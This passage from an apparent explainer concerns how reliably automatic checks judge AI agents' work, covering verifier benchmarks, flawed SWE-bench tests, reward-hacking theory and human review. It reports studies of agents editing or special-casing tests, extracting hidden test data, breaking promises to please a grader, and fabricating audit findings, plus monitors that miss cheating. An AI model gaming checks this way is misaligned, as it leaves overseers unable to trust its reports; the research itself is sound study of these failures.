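| Ordinary mistake | 2,629 | Fail |
| Cheat | 798 | Fail |

The researchers had to make sure that these verdicts were themselves correct, so they first put the cases and the benchmarks' original verifiers through six checks:

1. The original verifier gives the intended verdict on every case.
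2. It gives the same verdict when it runs again.
3. Each recorded verdict belongs to the right case and the right version of the verifier.
4. No two cases in a task look identical to the verifier but need opposite verdicts.
5. The cases expose three useless verifiers, which pass everything, fail everything, or pass only the reference solution.
6. The cases expose every deliberate alteration to the original verifier. The researchers made 1,410 such alterations.

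Of the 267 initial tasks, 45 were discarded because of faults in the original materials. In 35 of those 45, the original verifier had counted skipped tests as passed.

As verifiers, the 19 models rejected 79.2–96.3% of invalid results but accepted only 21.1–70.2% of valid ones. The overall score is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, so a verifier that always returns the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. In the harness that all the models shared, GPT-6-astra scored highest, at 62.1, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Anthropic's own harness, the best result for any model and harness.

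On average, the models' verifiers accepted 79.2% of valid results when checking tool calls, 40.2% when checking code, and 27.7% when checking data in an application, which is the kind of check the manager needs. Telling GPT-6-astra to reason for longer changed its overall score by about one point at most, raising it in one harness and lowering it in another.

### Verifiers that reject everything

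In records from nine models, verifiers that rejected every case in their task, good or bad, produced 87.9–96.0% of each model's false rejections. These verifiers look reliable when tested only with bad results, because they catch every mistake and every cheat. On tasks about application data, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers accepted none of the cheats, but they also accepted only 23.0% of the valid results.

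In one of these tasks, a bank customer wanted to close a credit card, and the agent had to submit an application for another card and record the reason for the closure. GPT-6-astra wrote a verifier that used a list of permitted tools to reject unrelated changes. The list omitted a read-only query for the customer's past disputes, which the task allowed. All nine valid results used this query, so the verifier rejected all nine without running them to see what the agent had achieved.

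The model had tried to test its verifier on a correct result of its own, but that result didn't include the query either. The test then failed for an unrelated reason, because the model had used up its allowed runs of the environment. It submitted the verifier anyway, while acknowledging that it had never seen the verifier pass a correct result.

Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers in detail. They chose them to explain failures, so the counts don't show how common each cause is. As with the bank verifier, the model never saw eight of them pass a complete, correct result. The other eight did pass one, but it was the model's own example and shared the verifier's mistaken assumption. One of these checked a repair to Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. It rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, although Django keeps ordinary code in such files and all four valid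 repairs changed one. The model's example changed a different file, so the verifier passed it.

More examples in that file would have passed too. Bad repairs wouldn't have exposed the fault either, because a verifier should reject them anyway. Tracing each condition back to the task would have exposed it, because nothing in the task forbids changes to `__init__.py`. Another verifier for the same task, which protected only the test files, accepted all four valid repairs and rejected all ten invalid ones. Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition, but they haven't measured how much it improves verifiers.

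Even one known good result would expose most of the worst verifiers. In a separate batch of 222 that GPT-6-astra wrote, 123 accepted every valid result, 23 accepted some and 76 accepted none. The average acceptance rate was 64.0%, but for the 146 verifiers that accepted anything valid it was much higher:

0.640 × 222 ÷ 146 ≈ 97%

Few verifiers perform near the average, because most either work well on valid results or don't work at all. A programmer can tell which kind a verifier is by preparing one correct merge and running the verifier on it.

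### What a pass is worth

Even if the manager knows how often a verifier errs, she can't tell how far to trust a pass without also knowing how many of the results are good to begin with. GPT-6-astra's verifiers accepted 67.4% of valid results and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones, so they let through 5.4% of the invalid ones. Here is what those rates would mean for 1,000 results:

| | Half are good | A tenth are good |
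|---|---|---|
| Good results that pass | 337 | 67 |
| Bad results that pass | 27 | 49 |
| Share of passes that are good | 93% | 58% |
| Good results that fail | 163 | 33 |

The verifier is the same in both columns. When only a tenth of the results are good, there are nine bad results for every good one, so even a small error rate lets through nearly as many bad results as good ones. In general, if g is the share of good results, a the share of good results the verifier accepts and f the share of bad results it accepts, then:

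share of passes that are good = g·a ÷ (g·a + (1 − g)·f)

When good results are rare, reducing false acceptances helps more than reducing false rejections. If the verifier accepted every good result, the share of accepted results that are good would rise only from 58% to 67%. Halving its false acceptances would raise that share to about 74%.

These figures are illustrative. The benchmark counts a missing decision against the verifier, so if a verifier crashes on a bad result, that result lowers the 94.6% even though the verifier never accepted it. This matters little for GPT-6-astra, for which only 19 of 4,993 decisions were missing. The averaging method matters more, since the benchmark gives each task equal weight, and giving each case equal weight would change the shares to 91% and 52%. Researchers also invented the bad results, and an agent's real mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

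The manager can estimate her own figures by reading a random sample of merges, including some that the checker failed. If the script has worked nearly every night so far, a pass is strong evidence. If she gives the agent a new kind of task that it usually gets wrong, a pass from the same checker deserves less trust.

### SWE-bench, a checker that many people relied on

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks from 2023 that developers have used widely to compare coding agents. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 Python projects and that the project's programmers later fixed. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own repair. Two sets of tests, which the agent can't see, then decide whether it succeeded:

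- Some tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct repair.
- Others pass both before and after, and check that the repair hasn't damaged anything else.

The first set comes from the change that originally fixed the problem. The programmers wrote those tests to confirm one particular repair, so the tests might not accept a different one. OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

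That screening missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned.
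- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the task didn't ask for. One original change had fixed three problems, and the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that were hard for its model. It found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among those it didn't audit.

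Some models passed these unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A pass on such a task is better evidence of what the model has memorised than of how well it programs.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

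OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Many of the tests barely checked what the task required, and one was itself wrong. The operator "is not one of" should return "true" for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, but the test expected "false".

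OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its own audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, date to July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. It describes four main faults, which cause different errors:

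| Fault | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Strict tests require details that the task doesn't mention | False rejection |
| The task leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce | False rejection |
| The tests cover too little of what the task asks for | False acceptance |
| The task misleads the agent about what the tests require | False rejection |

The two reviews disagreed most about tests that cover too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), published in October, presents a cleaned version.

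### Measuring both errors

Later studies measured the two kinds of error separately. Aggarwal and Hu looked for tests that are too strict. They had two models judge whether each task's tests would accept every reasonable repair. Both models judged the tests too strict for 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks where people had already established whether the tests were too strict, the pair flagged 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

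To test these judgements, the researchers had a model loosen only the test requirements that the task didn't state. The loosened tests still had to fail the unrepaired code and pass the original repair. They then retried 2,186 repairs that had failed on the flagged tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and 61% passed. Some of those repairs may still be wrong, because loosening any test lets more repairs pass. When the model had to loosen tests that seemed fair, 29% of the failed repairs passed, and most of those the researchers inspected were incomplete.

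Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, looked for the opposite error in 4,487 results that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each result, one agent looked for task requirements that the result might violate and wrote new tests for them, keeping only those that the reference solution passed. A second agent rejected tests for anything the task didn't require. By this standard, 34.4% of the results broke a requirement. The share was 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% for SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% for DeepSWE, whose developers had written the tests by hand to avoid this problem. In one DeepSWE task, the tests checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another, and a coding agent passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it unreadable.

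Looking at real results before finishing the test cases helps. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues compared tests that an agent wrote from the task alone with a larger set that also drew on audits of up to three passing results per task. The first set caught 13.4% of the faulty results that the full audit had found, and the larger one caught 72.4%. But the larger set also rejected many results that the full audit had accepted, mainly because the tasks were unclear. The manager's programmer could likewise audit a few of the first merges that pass, check with her that any new problems are mistakes, and add those mistakes to the test cases.

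Which error is more likely depends partly on who wrote the checker. Zhang and colleagues found that model-written verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct results, while official verifiers more often accepted wrong ones. If a model writes the manager's checker, the programmer should start by testing it with different but valid merges. If the company has an old set of tests, starting with near-misses is better.

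### When a result fails and nobody knows why

People tend to blame the agent when a result fails. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which has agents rebuild old software, reports 28 faults in its verifiers. Of these, 24 made a verifier reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers first thought the model was wrong. False rejections are visible, as with the manager's "last modified" dates, but someone still has to investigate them.

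If several separately written programs agree with each other and disagree with the checker, the checker may be wrong. However, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) warns that five runs of a model can share one mistaken convention and produce the same pattern. It also shows that a stricter set of tests isn't always right. The researchers examined 2,821 programs that had passed a lenient set of tests and failed a stricter one. They first classed 69% as wrong, but the figure fell to 48% as they refined their criteria, partly because some of the extra tests rejected correct code.

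Formal specifications can contain such faults too. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for formally verified software, lets an agent prove that a specification is faulty instead of writing a program that satisfies it. The agent can prove that no program could meet the specification, or that several specifications can each be met alone but not together. The conflicting tests from the manager's sales and accounts departments would be an example of the second kind, so failing them would not be the agent's fault.

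### Which error costs more

Counting errors isn't enough to choose a checker, because the two kinds can have very different costs. Suppose it takes the manager ten minutes to look at a good merge that the checker failed, and four hours to repair a bad one that it passed. With the rates above and 1,000 merges, half of them good, the costs are:

163 false rejections × 10 minutes ≈ 27 hours

27 false acceptances × 4 hours = 108 hours

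There are six times as many false rejections, but the false acceptances cost four times as much in total. She should therefore prefer a stricter checker, even if it rejects more good merges. False acceptances are even worse when nobody can undo the result, as with an email to customers, when nobody will look at it again, or when an agent may keep trying until something passes.

False rejections matter more when good results are rare and a second look takes little time. Suppose a bank has an agent search its payment software for security holes, and a checker filters the findings before a programmer sees them. A false acceptance wastes an hour of the programmer's time, but a false rejection can leave a real hole open to thieves. The bank should accept a checker that passes many false alarms, as long as the programmer has time to read them.

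The manager can make a different choice for each requirement. Her checker can block the email if it doesn't recognise one of the recipients, since after a false rejection she only has to glance at the list. If the email is three words over the limit, the checker can warn her instead of blocking it.

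## What changes when an agent is trained or selected by the check

The manager's checker has so far judged one merge at a time. Suppose she now tells the agent to keep trying until a merge passes. The checker is the same, but she sees only the merges that passed, and some may have passed because of a gap in its conditions. The longer the agent tries, the more likely it is to find such a gap.

### Twenty tries at one check

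Suppose the agent can't do a particular merge correctly, and each different wrong merge has a 5.4% chance of passing, roughly the rate for GPT-6-astra's verifiers. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of twenty wrong merges passes is:

1 − (1 − 0.054)^20 ≈ 67%

A better verifier helps, but less and less as the attempts mount up:

| Wrong merges tried | Chance that one passes, at 5.4% each | Chance that one passes, at 2.7% each |
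|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 5 | 24% | 13% |
| 20 | 67% | 42% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 94% |

For twenty attempts to be as safe as one, the verifier could accept at most 0.28% of wrong merges, about a twentieth of the original rate.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If the 5.4% came from a few tasks on which the verifier passes everything, extra attempts at any other task wouldn't help the agent, and 67% would be too high. But an agent that reads why it failed and adjusts its next attempt has a rising chance of passing, so 67% could also be too low.

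A developer can select by a check by retrying until an attempt passes, or by trying ten versions of an agent and keeping the one that passes most often. Reinforcement learning selects more strongly, because each pass makes similar attempts more likely, and training can involve millions of attempts.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists encountered this problem long before AI developers did. Goodhart's law is the observation that pursuing a measure tends to worsen the results the measure was supposed to track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, trace the law to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. One of their examples is universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

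Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why this happens to workers with several tasks. If an employer can measure only one task and pays for it, the worker shifts attention from the other tasks to that one. A salesman paid a bonus for each new customer will neglect his existing customers. An employer who needs both kinds of work may do better to pay a fixed wage, even if one kind can be measured well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus.

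The comparison with an AI agent is loose because a model doesn't get tired of being tactful. It can keep writing tactful emails as long as tact doesn't hurt its results on the check. But if the check requires three facts in at most 80 words, the polite phrases are the easiest words to cut.

### When a proxy can't be exploited

Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to train on a substitute for what people want. They call the substitute a proxy reward. A policy, written π, is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, possibly with some randomness, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. A true reward (1) and a proxy (2) are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that:

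J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

This means the agent could raise its score by switching from π′ to π while doing worse by the true standard. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it, with nothing in between. The kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room, so skipping it to clean one of them never lowers the owner's total.

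That safety disappears once the robot can act with some probability:

| What the robot does | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always cleans the attic and nothing else | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always cleans the kitchen, and the attic nine days in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy favours the first robot, although the second does almost twice as much useful work. Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the available policies include every small variation of at least one policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all equal. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, but it assumes nothing about how the environment works. Restricting the agent to policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

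With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy usually exists. The original theorem required only two policies that behave differently, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this to require policies that differ in more than one direction. With just two policies, a second reward can only rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally, so no useful proxy can differ from the true reward.

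The theorem shows that a gap exists, but not that an agent will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only misranked policy is one that training would never reach, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. A language model also can't produce every possible combination of probabilities, so the theorem may not strictly apply to it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical test, under which reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy does worse by the true reward than the policy it is compared with. For the manager, that would mean an agent whose merges pass more often after training but are worse than before.

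### Habits that spread without being rewarded

Training can also spread a habit that the check never looks at. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the extent to which an answer shows some trait, and ω the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that answer. If the trait depends only on the answer's text, its average level T changes by:

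ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if the answers that training makes more likely also tend to show the trait. Suppose half the agent's emails blame the sales team for the duplicates, and these emails happen to be more precise. A check that tests only the figures, not the blame, passes 60% of them and 40% of the others. If the next version writes emails like those that passed, in the same proportions, 60% of its emails will blame the team. ω is 1.2 for the blaming emails and 0.8 for the rest, so the covariance is 0.1, which equals the rise from 50% to 60%. If precision and blame stayed linked, the share would reach 98% after ten such rounds.

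Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that solved multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training question came with a user's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the experiment. Only correct answers earned a reward. The equation closely predicted how much training raised or lowered the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. This supports the mechanism, but the model had only half a billion parameters and training lasted 100 steps.

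### Passing tests that contradict the task

To find out how often agents pass a check by going against the evident intent of the instructions, researchers need tasks whose checks no honest result can pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing benchmarks. If the task is to recognise prime numbers, for example, a changed test might pass only if 7 is classified as not prime. They instructed agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass broke the instructions.

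The researchers changed the tests in two ways. In the one-off version, a test expects a wrong result. In the conflicting version, a second test contradicts the first, so no sensible program can pass both. GPT-5 had these pass rates, where the ideal is zero:

| Tasks | Version | GPT-5's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 349 repairs from SWE-bench Verified | One-off | 76% |
| 349 repairs from SWE-bench Verified | Conflicting | 54% |
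| 103 self-contained programming puzzles | One-off | 2.9% |

Some agents edited the tests, and others added a special case for the tested input or changed how the program compares values. For the repairs, the 54% figure is easier to interpret. An agent that meets one odd test in a large project may believe that the behaviour is intended, but it is unlikely to believe that two contradictory tests are both correct.

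These rates describe what agents do when honest work can't pass the check, so they overstate how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, perhaps because cheating also requires some understanding of the code.

### Learning to please the grader

An agent that games a test may have picked up a trick that works on tests of that kind. It may also have learned something broader, which is to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the broader tendency in saved versions of OpenAI's model o3, taken from different stages of one training run that included no safety training:

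1. They made two copies of a saved version and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles.
2. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.
3. Both copies then did the same task. They had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the work only by breaking the promise.

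| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A version from late in training might simply absorb documents better. To test this, Højmark and colleagues set several authorities against one another over harmless choices of programming style. As training went on, the grader's preferences gained influence when they conflicted with those of users or company leaders, or with European law. Little changed in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Training on gameable tests had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 points in the openly available model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version of it that had learned to cheat on unit tests. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the rise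 was only from 2 points to 15.

The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The result still matters for interpreting a pass. If an agent is honest only where it expects a grader to reward honesty, its good behaviour under a check is weak evidence of how it treats requirements that nobody checks.

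Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if the training tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start, presumably because tricks specific to one kind of task don't work on others.

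### What the remedies achieve

ImpossibleBench measured several remedies on the conflicting tasks:

| Remedy | Who was tested, and on what | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, repairs | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and call a person | GPT-5, repairs | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and call a person | o3, repairs | 49% | 12% |
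| One submission instead of several | Average of all models, repairs | 38% | 33% |

**Hidden tests.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access worked best on models that cheated mainly by editing tests, and it did not prevent other kinds of cheating. Hidden tests can also leak. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

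**Limits on attempts.** Allowing only one submission lowered cheating by five points and honest passes on the ordinary tasks from 83% to 80%. The effect was much smaller than the calculation for twenty attempts suggests, probably because agents that could see the tests didn't need luck to pass them.

**Varied checks.** If two verifiers each accept 5.4% of wrong merges and their errors are independent, requiring both to accept a merge lets through only 0.29% of wrong ones. The chance that at least one of twenty wrong merges passes then falls from 67% to about 6%. But if each verifier accepts 67.4% of good merges, as GPT-6-astra's verifiers did, only 45% of good merges would pass both. The verifiers' errors are also unlikely to be independent.

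Changing the form of the check may help more than adding another of the same kind. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation by itself, in two different ways, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to game. They also had to include models without hidden bad behaviour, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms.

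A penalty works only on cheating that somebody detects. In ImpossibleBench, model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on puzzles and 42–65% on repairs. One monitor accepted an agent's excuse that its change preserved compatibility with older software, although the change contradicted the task. Suppose a pass earns one point and stopping honestly earns nothing. If the monitor catches 42% of cheating, the penalty must exceed 0.58 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 1.4 points to make cheating worse than stopping. Even then, training favours whatever cheating the monitor misses. Højmark and colleagues add that penalties may teach a model when graders will object without changing its goals. They cite earlier work in which training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

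A person who grades results that played no part in training or selection can notice a gap between the check and the instruction that the agent has learned to exploit. Skalse and colleagues recommend such validation before deploying an agent trained on a learned reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses feedback to correct the proxy reward, and proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the corrected proxy does no worse than a reference policy. The closest result in ImpossibleBench comes from giving agents the option to call a person. It shows how often agents hand over a faulty task, but not how well people then judge it.

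### Whether better verifiers and instructions are enough

One reply is that agents cheat because people give them faulty tests and vague instructions, so the solution is to write better ones. The puzzle results strongly support this. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop at a flawed test, with no significant loss in performance on the ordinary puzzles. The newer Claude models in ImpossibleBench also cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so developers can evidently reduce cheating.

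The repairs support it much less. With the same kind of strict instructions, GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the conflicting tasks, and o3 cheated on a third of the puzzles. Cheating also hasn't simply faded as models improved. METR detected a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Better verifiers make any one wrong result less likely to pass, but more attempts can cancel that gain, as the table for 2.7% shows.

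Rewards during training can also weaken the effect of an instruction. The option to stop worked well on agents that were already trained. But if a developer trained an agent in that setting and gave it a point for every pass and nothing for stopping, each successful cheat would make it less likely to stop. The agent needs some credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Somebody then has to check those reports, because stopping early is also an easy way to avoid hard work.

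The manager isn't training anything, so her position is easier. She can limit the agent to three attempts and let it report that it can't do a merge instead of having to produce one. If a wrong merge has a 5.4% chance of passing on each attempt, the chance that one gets through in three attempts is about 15%. She can also leave one condition, such as the comparison of orders, out of the feedback and check it only on the agent's final merge. If that check fails, she shouldn't explain why and ask for another try, because the agent would then be working towards that condition too.

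## How much of what people want escapes automatic checks

Even a faultless checker would leave some of what the manager wants untested. The unchecked remainder is the part of her intent that no automatic check covers. Its size is hard to state because "the checks cover 80% of what she wants" could mean 80% of her requirements, her tasks, the value of the work or her own verdicts.

Suppose she gives the same instruction once a week for 50 weeks and reads every result herself:

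| What the percentage counts | How the manager's case comes out | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A program alone can check 7 of the 11 | 64% |
| Tasks | A program can check everything she wants in none of the 50 | 0% |
| Value | The 7 checkable requirements protect €900 of the €1,000 that a good merge is worth to her | 90% |
| Verdicts | The program's verdict matches hers on 46 of the 50 results | 92% |

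The euro amounts and the 46 matches are invented, but the difference between the rows is realistic. The share of requirements depends on how finely someone splits the instruction, since "don't break anything" could count as one requirement or fifty. The share of tasks is zero because every email has to be tactful, which a program can't check, so no task can be checked completely. The share of value is high because lost orders cost her far more than a tactless email.

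The 92% is also less impressive than it looks. If she accepts 40 of the 50 results, a program that passes everything already agrees with her 40 times. The real checker agrees 6 more times out of a possible 10, so measured from that starting point it covers 60%:

(46 − 40) ÷ (50 − 40) = 60%

Researchers have mostly measured verdicts, because people accept, reject and vote on work anyway and leave a record when they do.

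### What reviewers reject after the tests pass

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of automatic and human verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks graded by hidden tests. METR recruited four maintainers (the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change.

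The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them were already part of the project. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose work maintainers would accept on 34% of the tasks scored 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average, compared with 35 points before it. Even allowing for the maintainers' strictness, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project.

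The 68% also shows that a checker could never match every review. Many of the rejected human changes were nearly good enough. METR asked how close each change was to being acceptable, and about 85% of the human ones were at least 80% of the way there, so maintainers often disagreed only about the final details.

Maintainers rejected AI-written changes because they didn't solve the problem, broke other code or were badly written, for example by ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

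More thorough tests could catch some of these faults, but probably not most of them. Yao and colleagues audited results that had passed SWE-bench Verified and found that 7.6% broke a requirement of the task. The two studies covered different results, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that maintainers reject a lot of work for reasons that aren't in the task description.

METR's figures may overstate the problem in some ways. Agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after a review, and METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the faults. The maintainers also had to work without the automated tests and style checks they normally use. However, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so METR measured the 24-point gap on agents well behind the current ones. Acceptance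 seemed to be rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release, that difference fell to 4 points a year, well within the margin of error.

### Writing the objections down

A maintainer who rejects a change for a reason that no test covers can often turn that reason into a new criterion. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark this way. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task writing down what would make them accept a change. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the agent may touch, or require the agent's own tests to fail on the old code, which shows that those tests detect the problem. A model judge assesses matters such as readability.

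In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING`, which prints warnings, and use it throughout a project. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and the rest with the old command. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will end up there. The maintainer made using the function throughout the project a blocking criterion, so a change that violates it scores zero. A change that meets all the blocking criteria gets a score based on the weights of all the criteria it meets.

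Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. If the user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, for instance, the agent should fix both. Scores fell for every model that Cognition compared on both versions:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Drop from version 1.1 |
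|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These scores measure how well a change meets criteria that maintainers wrote in advance. They don't continue METR's series, in which maintainers read each change and decided whether to accept it. A score of 49.1% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the work.

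FrontierCode shows that current models miss much of what maintainers expect but don't state, and that maintainers can turn many of those expectations into checks. Human programmers miss them too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. Cognition's audits often found cases that the original programmers overlooked, including a security hole.

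### Predicting what people prefer

FrontierCode's maintainers could explain their objections, but people often prefer one piece of work to another without being able to say why. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of such preferences can be captured by programs and written criteria. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields and 317 million judgements that people had already made. These judgements were decisions by gatekeepers (such as accepting an academic paper), selections by experts (such as prizes) and votes by a community (such as upvotes on a joke).

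From these records they made 42 prediction tasks. In each one, a predictor reads texts it hasn't seen before and tries to tell which ones people favoured. They compared three predictors:

| Predictor | What it can use | An example for changes to code |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Features that a program can compute | How many failing tests now pass |
| Programs and written criteria | The same features, plus a model judge's scores on criteria in ordinary language | Whether the message explains what changed and why |
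| Trained model | The text itself, with the scores as an optional aid | Any pattern in the text, named or not |

The trained model plays the same role as a reward model.

Spangher and colleagues scored each predictor by its AUC. This is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen text that people didn't favour. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. The share of preference that written criteria recover is then:

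share = (AUC of programs and criteria − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of trained model − 0.5)

For upvotes on short stories on the forum Reddit, programs and criteria together reached 0.665 and the trained model 0.792:

(0.665 − 0.5) ÷ (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 ÷ 0.292 ≈ 57%

Subtracting 0.5 removes what guessing would achieve, much as the manager's 60% excludes the verdicts that a program could match by passing everything.

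Programs alone recovered between 13% and 80% of the predictable preference. With written criteria added, the share was at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Those are figures for whole fields, and single tasks varied more. The share fell as low as 72% for one task in code and 74% for one in mathematics. In fiction and academic work, it depended heavily on who was judging:

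| What people decided | Share that programs and written criteria recover |
|---|---|
| Which stories go on a best-of list | All of it |
| Which papers win prizes | 64% |
| Which papers a conference accepts | 61% |
| Which papers other researchers cite | 58% |
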